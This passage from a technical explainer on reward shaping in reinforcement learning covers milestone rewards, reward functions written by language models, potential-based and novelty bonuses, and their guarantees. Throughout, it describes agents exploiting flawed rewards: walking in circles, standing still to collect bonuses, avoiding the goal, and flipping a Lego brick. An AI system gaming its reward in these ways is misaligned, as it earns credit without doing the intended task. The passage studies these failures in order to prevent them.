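Zhai and colleagues also worked out how much one-time milestones can speed up learning. They analysed value iteration, a calculation that starts every state at a value of zero. In each round, it resets each state's value to the most that any action can yield, counting the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Suppose a key is 6 moves from the start, the door is 8 moves from the key, and the goal is 7 moves beyond the door. If only the goal gives a reward, the first round assigns a positive value only to states one move from the goal. Each later round extends this by one move, so the starting state has a value of zero until round 21. Before then, the agent has no reason to prefer one opening move over another.

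With rewards for the key and the door as well as the goal, positive values spread from all three places at once. After 8 rounds, they cover the longest gap between milestones. An agent that follows the highest values can then get from the start to the key, then to the door, and then to the goal. In Zhai and colleagues' own example, a 4×4 maze with two milestones, the number of rounds falls from 8 to 3.

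They prove this for what they call the one-way single-path setting, which covers puzzles where nothing happens by chance, the agent can reach each milestone only once per episode, and every route to the goal passes through all the milestones in the same order. The agent still learns a shortest route, because every route collects the same rewards and discounting favours collecting them sooner.

Value iteration assumes a complete map, whereas a learning agent also has to find the milestones. Intermediate rewards still helped learning agents in their experiments. In a 7×7 maze with a single path, all the Q-learning agents trained with intermediate rewards reached the goal after 36 episodes, compared with 10% of those trained without them. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove a related result, that a modified exploration algorithm can learn from fewer attempts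 when a good enough estimate of the states' values lets it rule out part of the environment.

### The price of a choice of routes

Many puzzles have several routes, and each may pass different milestones. In this one-way multi-path setting, the rewards can lead the agent to take a longer route.

Zhai and colleagues tested this in a 9×9 maze with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The agent earned 2 points for each key it picked up and each door it opened, once per episode. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. When reaching the goal earned 10 points, the agent settled on a 24-step route and collected 12 points on the way. It learned to take the shortest route when the reward for reaching the goal was 1,000 points.

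The discount factor of 0.9 explains the difference. A goal reward of 10 is worth about 3.1 if the agent earns it on step 12 and 0.9 on step 24. The extra keys and doors can make up for that loss of 2.2. With a goal reward of 1,000, the loss is about 225, far more than all the keys and doors in the maze are worth.

Even with a larger goal reward, though, agents took much longer to learn an efficient route than to learn to reach the goal. With the reward at 1,000, all 100 agents reached the goal after 150 episodes but took 22.5 steps on average. They needed 3,150 episodes to reduce this to 12.2.

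The theory is also more limited when there are several routes. Zhai and colleagues give conditions under which the agent always heads for the nearest milestone and so eventually reaches the goal. Suppose each milestone gives a reward R and the nearest is d moves away, so it is worth at least γᵈ⁻¹R. A milestone one move further away might lead to a long chain of others, each h moves apart, worth up to γᵈR/(1 − γʰ) in total. The nearer milestone is certain to be the better choice only if γ + γʰ ≤ 1. With γ = 0.9, the milestones would have to be at least 22 moves apart, but the shortest route through the whole maze is 12 steps. Zhai and colleagues note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their agents succeeded without meeting them.

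Designers can avoid the detour by turning the milestones into a potential, as Ng and colleagues did with their numbered flags. Zhai and colleagues consider potentials hard to construct in practice, but in this maze the number of doors opened would work as one.

### Asking a language model to write the reward

The choice between a one-time reward and a reward at every step matters more when nobody writes the reward function by hand. Language models can now write one from a description of a puzzle. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when they do.

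The system gave a description of the puzzle to Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it to write a short Python function. The function runs after each move and returns the reward used for training. Its inputs are what the agent sees, the move the agent made, the task reward, and facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. The function also has a small memory that lasts for the episode, so it can record that the agent has already received the reward for the key.

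The system then works as follows:

1. PPO trains an agent with this reward for 500 episodes, as a trial.
2. The software measures how often the agent solved the puzzle and how much reward it earned, and checks these figures for signs of trouble.
3. The language model receives its old code, the figures and any warnings, and writes a new version.
4. After at most three revisions, or sooner if the agent solves 95% of its trial episodes, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

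Wang and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of puzzles solved over the last 100 training episodes.

| Puzzle | No pseudo-reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
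| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The system helped most on puzzles that agents rarely solved without help. On DoorKey-8×8, success rose from 2.3% to 97.6%. Longer training does not explain the gain, because agents without pseudo-rewards solved 4.7% of puzzles even after 4,500 episodes. On KeyCorridor, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%, well above the rate achieved with a reward written by a person.

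The generated rewards mostly hurt performance on puzzles that agents could often solve without them. In LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap, the model's first reward reduced the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revising it recovered only part of the loss. Agents in FourRooms also did best with no pseudo-reward.

First attempts on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Most of these rewards either worked almost perfectly or hardly worked at all. Wang and colleagues trained five agents with each of five generated rewards and estimated that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%.

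### Three faults in the generated code

Wang and colleagues call the most damaging fault *reward flooding*, in which rewards at every step outweigh the reward for solving the puzzle. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved only about 5% of puzzles.

Suppose this were the only pseudo-reward. An agent circling a three-by-three block of squares makes eight forward moves and four turns per lap. With γ at 0.99, as in these experiments, circling forever earns a discounted return of about 1.3. Solving the puzzle in 25 steps, 15 of them forward, earns about 1.0, so the pseudo-reward has changed the optimal policy.

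Some of the language model's code also misused the puzzle's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but some code treated the numbers as compass directions. Other code tried to read information that the software did not provide. These errors were largely due to a brief prompt. When Wang and colleagues supplied a complete description, every reward function they used for training passed an automated check for such mistakes.

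In the remaining fault, the shaping rewards were too weak to guide the agent. This fault was rare and hard to distinguish from a failure of the learning algorithm.

Wang and colleagues print the code from one DoorKey-8×8 run. The first version gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. In the trial, the agent solved 29% of puzzles. The next version dropped the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, and success rose to 67%. A third version raised the milestone rewards to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploring, which brought success to 78%. The final version removed the exploration rewards and penalized the agent for standing still for 60 steps. With this version, the agent solved 99% of puzzles after full training.

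The holding bonus did less damage than the reward for walking forward, probably because solving the puzzle still earns more than holding the key. For an agent that has just picked up the key, holding it forever is worth 1.0, while opening the door and reaching the goal within 20 steps is worth between 1.1 and 1.2. The difference is small, though, and an agent that has not found the goal has not yet learned that solving the puzzle is worth more.

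### An alarm for high reward and low success

Wang and colleagues used a simple alarm to detect flooding. If the agent's mean shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 but it solves fewer than 20% of puzzles, the language model receives a warning that the agent may be collecting pseudo-rewards without finishing. A separate warning for weak shaping appears when the reward and success rate are both below 0.1.

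The alarm detects the agent that walks in circles, but it can also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose picking up the key and opening the door each earn 0.5, once per episode. An agent that has learned to open the door every time, but has only just begun to find the goal, averages more than 1 per episode while solving few puzzles. The alarm would prompt the language model to change a working reward, even though the agent is making good progress and can't collect any reward twice.

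There is some evidence that this happened. When Wang and colleagues removed the alarm, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey-8×8. They kept the alarm because it catches severe flooding and, they write, modestly protects UnlockPickup, but success on UnlockPickup also rose without it, from 21% to 25%. Each of these averages comes from only three runs. In another test with up to five runs per setting, making the alarm harder to trigger slightly lowered success on KeyCorridor.

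The clearest false alarms came from simulated running and hopping robots. These tasks have no finish line, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero, even when the reward reached about 2,000. The alarm went off after every trial, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the alarm with a check on whether the return was falling or had stopped rising. This change ended the false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' performance.

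The alarm can also miss flooding. In the DoorKey run with the holding bonus, the agent solved 29% of puzzles in the first trial, above the 20% limit. Under the published thresholds, no warning could have fired in that run, yet the language model removed the bonus. Its prompt always included a list of common mistakes, which began with an instruction not to add rewards at every step.

A more direct test would track the pseudo-rewards separately from the task reward. If the key gives 0.2 and the door 0.25, each only once, the agent can't earn more than 0.45 in pseudo-rewards per episode. A higher total means it has collected at least one of them repeatedly, just as a return above 20 did in the StarCraft battles. This test does not depend on how often the agent succeeds, so slow learning would not look like flooding. It would not detect a misread interface or an unnecessary detour.

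Short trials also limit what any alarm can detect. In three runs per setting, KeyCorridor success was 40% with trials of 500 episodes and 100% with trials of 800. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *RHYVE* that comparisons between candidate rewards were unreliable until the agent reached a certain level of skill.

### How much the feedback adds

The revised rewards clearly worked better than the first attempts, but by then the language model had received both better instructions and results from a trial. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out which of these mattered.

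In the first test, the model received only the success rate and mean reward, without warnings or a list of common mistakes. Success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor, so asking the model to try again was not enough. The second test restored the fixed list of common mistakes but left out the warnings based on each trial. Success recovered to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gaps of 10 and 16 points were too small, given the variation between runs, to show that the trial-specific warnings helped.

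In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the model the fixed list and a complete description of the interface before its first attempt. Both runs in a pair then revised that same attempt, so only the feedback differed. The researchers tested three language models on two puzzles, with ten pairs of runs for each combination of model and puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

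| Language model | Puzzle | First attempt, full instructions | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Revision may still have had an effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and the other six did not change. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so this comparison could not have met the usual one-in-twenty standard even without the correction. Better first attempts leave less room for improvement, and ten runs are too few to measure the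 smaller gains that are still possible.

Choosing among several rewards worked about as well as diagnosing one. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two candidates, kept the better one, and asked for two revisions of it without specific warnings. This took as many language model calls and as much training as the diagnostic method. Agents trained this way solved 98.4% of DoorKey-8×8 puzzles and 61.7% of KeyCorridor puzzles, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic method. Neither difference was statistically significant.

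The headline KeyCorridor success rate of 86.7% needs particular caution because four smaller sets of runs with the standard settings averaged 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%. The software normally describes events to the reward function in words, and removing these descriptions raised success from 55% to 87%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the descriptions led the model to write overly specific rules.

The result that holds up best is that a language model often writes a bad reward when given only a brief description, and does much better when told how the interface works and to give milestone rewards only once. Wang and colleagues present their method modestly, and note that the generated rewards are not potential-based and so carry no guarantee, even when the model follows the instructions.

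### Letting the model supply only a potential

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a way to get such a guarantee. The language model does not write the reward. It splits the task into subgoals, such as picking up the key, and gives each state a score from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. The software multiplies the score by a constant c and uses the result as the potential Φ. If g is the current subgoal, the pseudo-reward for moving from s to s′ is

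F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

They argue that, by the shaping theorem, the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are. This guarantee does not apply to code that can add arbitrary rewards, which can change the optimal policies.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked this on a puzzle with three states in a row, where an agent can move forward or stay. Moving forward remained the best policy under all four potentials they tried, including one with values up to 20 times the task reward.

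They have not yet tested the potential on a real puzzle. They trained agents on DoorKey-6×6 but set c to zero, which switches the shaping off, because scoring every move with a language model on their ordinary processors would have taken weeks. The experiment therefore tested only the subgoals. Agents with subgoals solved 9.3% of puzzles, compared with 28.1% for plain PPO. Each method had only three runs and about a sixteenth of the training this puzzle usually needs, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of subgoals.

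The result was poor because the language model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", while the software looked for phrases such as "unlock the door". The software never recognised a subgoal as complete, so every agent stayed on the first one throughout training. Hounwanou and colleagues list this mismatch among the likely failures of their method. They also warn that scores outside the permitted range would break the guarantee, that frequent replanning could require a lot of computation, and that a poor potential could slow learning without limit.

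### Two gaps in the guarantee

The proof has a problem that the paper does not list. The formula uses the same subgoal to score the states before and after a move, but the subgoal changes when the agent completes it. Suppose c is 1 and the agent picks up the key, which raises the score for that subgoal to 1. The next subgoal is to open the door, and the same state scores 0.3 for it. The next pseudo-reward starts from 0.3, so the formula never subtracts the drop of 0.7 from the agent's total reward.

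The terms cancel only while the subgoal stays the same. Each time the subgoal changes, the agent in effect keeps a one-time milestone reward, so it may again prefer a route that completes more subgoals. If failing at one subgoal brings a new list of easy ones, the agent may even gain reward by failing. The three-state check could not reveal this because it had no subgoals.

The fix is to use the new subgoal at the end of the move, so the pseudo-reward becomes γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). The potential then depends on both the state and the current subgoal, and all the terms cancel. But the agent would now lose 0.7 for completing a subgoal, which is poor guidance. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the potential, as Ng and colleagues did with their flags, would solve this.

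The other gap concerns how episodes end. In the three-state check, the best policy is worth 0.90 without shaping and 0.71 with a potential of 1 everywhere. Since 0.71 is 0.90 + 0.81 − 1, the final state must have kept its potential, contrary to the rule that Grześ established. This did no harm with only one ending, but in LavaGap, where falling into the lava also ends the episode, a badly wrong score could make dying earn more reward than solving the puzzle.

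*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a small model to pick which of two images is closer to the goal. A second network learns a potential between 0 and 0.9 from these choices, and the software correctly sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The goal gives a reward of 1, so the agent still gains at least 0.1 by finishing, even after losing its potential. In simulated robot tasks, this method sped up learning even though the small model made mistakes.

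### Milestones for agents that work in text

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, applied the idea to language-model agents in two text environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). They first tested whether models can recognise progress without special training. Shown two situations from the same task, seven models picked the one that was further along 92.5% of the time on average. When asked to place a situation on a list of milestones, they were right 74.7% of the time, compared with less than 20% for random guessing.

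The potential is the position of the highest milestone the agent has reached, on a scale from 0 to 1. The milestones come from the task description and one successful solution by an expert, so the method needs a solved example of each task. Adding the resulting pseudo-rewards improved success over training on the final outcome alone in every setup where Zhao and colleagues compared the two.

These gains do not come with the usual guarantee. Zhao and colleagues calculate each pseudo-reward with the discount factor γ, but add up the rewards with the discount factor γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is below 1, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. They do this deliberately so that the training credit can depend on when the agent made progress.

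It also makes the agent less likely to accept a temporary setback. Suppose γ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, and one move lowers the potential by 0.2 so that the next can raise it by 0.4. Together the two moves earn −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, although the agent has made progress. This may matter little in household tasks, where an agent seldom has to undo its progress, but it could steer the agent away from the solution on a Rubik's Cube, where good play regularly disturbs pieces that are already in place.

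## Rewards for reaching new states

A *novelty bonus* is a pseudo-reward for reaching states that the agent has seldom or never visited. Unlike milestone rewards, it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what progress looks like, and it works the same way in a maze as in a sliding puzzle. Researchers call pseudo-rewards of this general kind *intrinsic motivation*.

### Counting visits and measuring surprise

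The simplest novelty bonus needs only a table of visit counts. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) give the agent a bonus of α/n at each step, where n is the number of times it has been in its current state during the episode and α sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns α and the second earns α/2.

Counts are little use in a very large puzzle, where the agent almost never sees the same state twice, so designers use prediction error instead. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a network to predict what the agent will see after each move, and the bonus is the size of the network's error. Random Network Distillation (RND) trains a network to predict random but fixed features of the current state. With both methods, the error, and therefore the bonus, usually shrinks as the agent sees more similar states.

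The theorem about potentials on states does not cover these bonuses, because it applies only to pseudo-rewards that depend solely on the states before and after a move. A bonus based on visit counts can be α the first time the agent moves between two states and α/10 the tenth time it makes the same move, so it depends on more than the two states. A bonus based on prediction error depends on the network's weights, which in turn depend on everything the agent has seen in training.

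Adding the missing information to the state sometimes helps. Bahrpeyma thinks this can work when the potential depends on a summary of visit counts. If the potential depends on the learner's own networks, the state would have to include those networks, and he warns that a guarantee about this enlarged problem does not carry over to the original one. Many bonuses are not differences of potentials. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes this about E3B and NovelD, which reward novelty within an episode.

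If the count runs through the whole of training, the bonus for familiar states fades, leaving the agent with little but the task reward. If the count resets with each episode, the agent can keep earning the same bonuses, so any harm they do can continue throughout training.

### Sightseeing instead of solving

Suppose a designer gives the agent 0.02 for each new state it reaches in an episode of the 3×3 sliding puzzle, and 1 for solving it. With γ at 0.99, solving the puzzle in 20 moves gives a discounted return of about 1.2, while wandering through new states for all 1,000 steps gives about 2.0. The puzzle has 181,440 states, so the agent won't run out of new ones. The wandering agent never returns to an earlier state, so it isn't exploiting a reward cycle or collecting any bonus twice.

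With the bonus α/n, the agent can also increase its return by standing still, which Forbes and colleagues call "procrastinating". When the goal is close, waiting one step reduces the discounted value of the goal's reward of 1 by about 1 − γ. It also adds a bonus of α/k, where k is the state's count after the wait. With α at 0.025 and γ at 0.995, the reduction is 0.005, and waiting increases the return until the count reaches four. With α at 0.005 and γ at 0.99, waiting never increases the return.

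Prediction error has a different weakness, known as the noisy TV problem. If a screen in the maze shows random images, the network can never learn to predict the next one, so an agent with an ICM bonus may watch the screen indefinitely. RND avoids this problem if the screen shuffles a few familiar pictures, but not if it always shows new ones. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which the researchers who found it called "dancing with skulls". Agents with an RND bonus stayed close to deadly hazards because such moments were rare in their experience.

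### How much the bonuses changed behavior

Most evidence for such distractions is anecdotal, and experimenters often use games that agents can't learn without a bonus, which leaves no normal behavior for comparison. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues therefore used five MiniGrid puzzles, four of which PPO could usually learn without a bonus. They trained agents with no bonus, with a bonus based on visit counts over all of training, with ICM, and with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of moves random. They ran each combination of puzzle and bonus setting ten times.

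The bonuses often helped. Without one, two of the ten agents failed to learn DoorKey-8×8, and two failed on RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one. With either visit counts or ICM, all ten learned RedBlueDoors. On the larger DoorKey-16×16, four of the ten agents with visit counts learned the task, and no other agents did.

In FourRooms, by contrast, all three bonuses lowered the average reward, and the agents spent much of their time exploring rooms instead of heading for the goal.

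To compare behavior directly, the researchers ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps and counted how often each one stood on each square. They added up how much these counts differed from those of the agent without a bonus, then divided the total by the number of steps. A score of 0 means the two agents spent the same share of their time on each square, and 2 means they never used the same square.

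| Puzzle | Visit count | Entropy | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Empty room | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

These differences are sizeable, but they don't always mean the agents behaved worse. The difference of 0.99 came from agents that went to the red door and then seemed to ignore the blue one. The difference of 0.77 in the empty room came from agents that found an almost perfect route, while the agents without a bonus sometimes took a slower one. Separate runs without any bonus would also differ from one another, and the researchers did not measure by how much. They conclude that the side effects may be less undesirable than the literature suggests, which seems fair for puzzles this small.

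### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues' remedy, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), gives the agent its bonuses as usual and then subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. The amount subtracted has to be larger than the original bonus because later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰ as much, so cancelling a bonus of 0.02 requires a penalty of 0.02/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.055.

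If the episode has N steps and the bonuses are F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, the pseudo-reward on the last step is

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

Discounting multiplies this by γᴺ⁻¹, which gives −(F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …), the negative of the discounted pseudo-rewards the agent has already collected. The discounted pseudo-rewards add up to zero in every episode, so every policy has the same expected return as it would with the task reward alone.

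This scheme is potential-based, although nobody has to choose a potential. Let U_t be the discounted total of the bonuses still to come at step t, so U_t = F_t + γU_{t+1}. If the potential at step t is −U_t, the usual formula gives γ(−U_{t+1}) + U_t, which is F_t. Any bonus is therefore a difference of potentials except at the end of the episode, which the repayment corrects.

The proof assumes that episodes end and that a bonus never depends on later moves. Partway through an episode, the bonuses received so far must still be subtracted from the agent's reward. As long as the amount to be subtracted is the same whichever move comes next, it can't affect the agent's choice. Bonuses based on visit counts or prediction errors meet the second assumption, but *empowerment*, a bonus for states from which the agent's actions have a large influence on what follows, generally does not. The method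 works however the software calculates the bonuses, even if they depend on a network's weights.

In a puzzle, however, solving it triggers the deduction that offsets the earlier bonuses. If an agent has earned a bonus of 0.02 on every move and solves the puzzle on move 200, it receives 1 and loses about 12.8. An inexperienced agent could easily learn to avoid ending episodes. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalized version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the final deduction is zero on average.

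They then generalized the method as *generalized reward matching* (GRM), which can cancel each bonus with a deduction at any later time. In their experiments, the deduction came after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that was sooner.

### Results on DoorKey and at the cliff

The table shows results on DoorKey-8×8 with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting in which waiting is most often advantageous. The time limit is 640 steps.

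| Bonus | Training steps to converge (millions) | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 634.8 |
| Plain visit count | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | never | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalized | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalized | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalized | 1.67 | 37.5 |

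With the plain bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal but took about 25 more steps than necessary, as expected if it was delaying to collect more bonuses. With the smaller bonus and γ at 0.99, where waiting never increases the discounted return, it took 37.3 steps, compared with 35.9 for an agent with no bonus. The results seem to come from one training run per method, with 16 copies of the puzzle in parallel, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

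The delay before a bonus is subtracted can be too long or too short. Forbes and colleagues argue that a delay helps because the agent takes longer to learn that the bonuses cancel out, and explores in the meantime. If learning this takes too long, the agent keeps some of its detours, which would explain the 51.2 steps. With a delay of one step, it may stop exploring too early. Ten steps worked well here, but the theory gives no reason to choose that number.

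In another test, an agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. It didn't need a bonus, so the test showed whether adding one would do harm. Q-learning found the best route in about 500 episodes without a bonus, but with plain RND it needed around 4,000 to earn similar rewards. The normalized repayment methods learned about as fast as the agent with no bonus.

### Treating what the agent knows as part of the state

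Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to cancelling all pseudo-rewards when an episode ends. What the agent learned about the maze in one episode is still useful in the next, so they think the agent should keep its reward for gathering information.

Their framework treats learning itself as a larger puzzle, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Each state of this puzzle consists of the agent's position and everything it has observed, its past actions, and the rewards it has received. A state can be valuable because the position is good or because the information is useful. Searching an empty corner of a maze is valuable because it leaves less to search. Watching a noisy TV has no value because the images don't help the agent get more reward. A novelty bonus works well when novelty is a good indicator of useful information.

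A potential φ can then be a function of the whole history h, such as the number of different states the agent has visited, and the pseudo-reward is γφ(h′) − φ(h). Lidayan and colleagues prove that pseudo-rewards of this form never change which *learning method* is best, and that no other form guarantees this. The result applies directly to meta-learning, in which one program trains another to learn well.

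The researchers tested it on a game with two levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and ten pulls per game. At first, the meta-learner produced agents that switched levers too often. To correct this, the researchers counted the pulls of whichever lever had paid out first. With this count as a potential, the meta-learner found the best strategy sooner. When they used the count itself as a reward, the meta-learner settled on agents that stuck with the first lever to pay out, even when it was the worse one.

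The shaped reward needs a further condition when an ordinary agent looks for the policy that scores best in an episode. After the terms cancel, γᴺφ(h) remains from the end of the episode, so a policy that ends with more knowledge has an advantage. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if the potential never decreases and has an upper limit, since such a potential must at some point almost stop rising. From then on, a policy that is best under the shaped reward is also very nearly best at the real task.

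The theorem doesn't establish how soon that point comes. A count of the different states visited can't exceed the number of states in the puzzle, but the 4×4 sliding puzzle has so many that an agent is unlikely to come near that limit in training. If episodes are short, such a potential could favor exploration over solutions throughout training. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. When an episode ends early because the agent solves the puzzle, or for any other reason, the software has to add the pseudo-rewards for the missing steps at the end.

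### A car that has to go backwards

In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal. It has to gain speed by first climbing the opposite slope. It receives a reward of -1 at every step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

Lidayan and colleagues first rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley. PPO soon learned to climb higher but avoided the goal, because reaching it would have ended the pseudo-rewards. Next they used the same distance as an ordinary potential. This removed the incentive to avoid the goal but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the car lost its reward each time it rolled back down.

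The third version's potential was the greatest distance the car had ever reached in training, smoothed so that one lucky swing did not count in full. This potential never falls, and the width of the track limits it. The car no longer lost credit when it rolled back, and over ten runs the agents learned to reach the goal sooner than with no pseudo-reward.

Prediction error rises and falls, so it doesn't meet the condition as it stands. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. The first is an ordinary potential, based on the error of a network that doesn't change during an episode, and it draws the agent to unfamiliar states. The second records the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached on a fixed set of test moves. In a row of eight states with a noisy TV near the start and the task reward at the far end, an agent with the original curiosity bonus settled in front of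 the TV. With the two potentials, it reached the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus.

### When repayment comes too late

The tests of PBIM on small grids had episodes of at most 640 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode can last 4,500 steps and agents seldom earn any reward without a bonus. With γ at 0.99, the penalty that offsets a first-step bonus at the end of such an episode is about 10¹⁹ times as large as the bonus. Penalties of this size did occur, and they ruined the training. The agents learned almost immediately to stand still and never earned any task reward.

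GRM worked better the sooner it subtracted each bonus, and best with a delay of one step. But GRM agents still earned significantly less than agents with the plain RND bonus, which GRM is meant to make safe. Fading the bonus out by the middle of training also preserves the optimal policy, but the agents' scores fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

Results for GRM were more mixed in the smaller study by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues. With visit counts, GRM raised the number of successful runs out of ten from four to six on DoorKey-16×16, but lowered it from ten to seven on RedBlueDoors. If GRM had restored the behavior of agents without a bonus, the divergence scores should have fallen, but they fell in only five of twelve comparisons. GRM's guarantee concerns the best policy, which many of these agents had not trained long enough to find.

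Ordinary potentials can have a similar problem. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes agents that had to pass through a gap in a line of lava. A potential based on straight-line distance did not detectably speed up learning, and early in training it more than doubled the number of deaths. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so stepping into the lava brought an immediate gain.

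Forbes and colleagues address the failure on Montezuma's Revenge by correcting a bonus only where it would mislead the agent. Their method, ADOPS, separately estimates the task reward and the bonuses that will follow each move. If a move is worse than the agent's usual play on task reward alone, but the bonus would make it look better, ADOPS reduces the bonus just enough to prevent this. It raises the bonus when a better move would look worse. Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does.

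The proof relies on accurate estimates, but the estimates are poor early in training. The researchers therefore also tried a version that starts with the plain bonus and gradually phases in the correction. Over 20 runs, this version had the best results of all the methods and was the only one to beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). With the correction still weak early in training, the agent had almost no protection against a misleading bonus while it did most of its exploring.

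## Lego stacking and a cleaning robot: milestones that accept the wrong state

A test for progress can also accept a state the designer did not intend, and the agent then has to reach that state only once.

### A brick turned upside down

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. The arm never learned the task from a reward for the finished stack alone, so the researchers added rewards for partial progress. In the final version, the agent earns 0.125 per step when its fingers are close to the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. Additional rewards increase smoothly as the arm nears the brick and as the brick nears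 its destination.

While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, one agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. They attributed this to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues later wrote, more specifically, that the agent earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The accounts differ on whether the reward was for grasping or stacking, but in both the agent flipped the brick because the software measured its height from the wrong place.

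No threshold on the height of a brick's bottom face can accept the stack and reject a flipped brick. The bottom face of an upright brick is at height 0 on the table, and one brick height up when it sits on an identical brick. If the brick lies upside down on the table, its bottom face is also one brick height up, or slightly higher because it rests on its studs. Flipping is also much easier than lining up two bricks, so the agent can start earning reward sooner. If the reward keeps growing with height, balancing the brick upside down on the other one earns even more, so the intended stack is not the best policy with either kind of reward.

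This agent has no reward cycle to exploit, so the fix has to be a better test. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding two conditions. The brick's top face must be above its bottom face, which rules out a flipped brick, and its bottom face must line up with the top face of the blue brick, which rules out a brick resting on anything else.

Both conditions are easy to miss in advance because a designer usually checks a test against the states in a successful attempt, here a brick on the table, in the gripper and on the other brick. The brick is upright in all three, so the test gives the right answers even though it doesn't check which way up the brick is. The final reward also relies on an unwritten condition. The software checks the height and not the grip because, as Popov and colleagues note, a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

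In a small puzzle, a computer can list every state that passes a test. For example, the faulty check from the 3×3 sliding puzzle tests only whether each row contains the right tiles. All three rows pass in 108 reachable positions, only one of which is solved.

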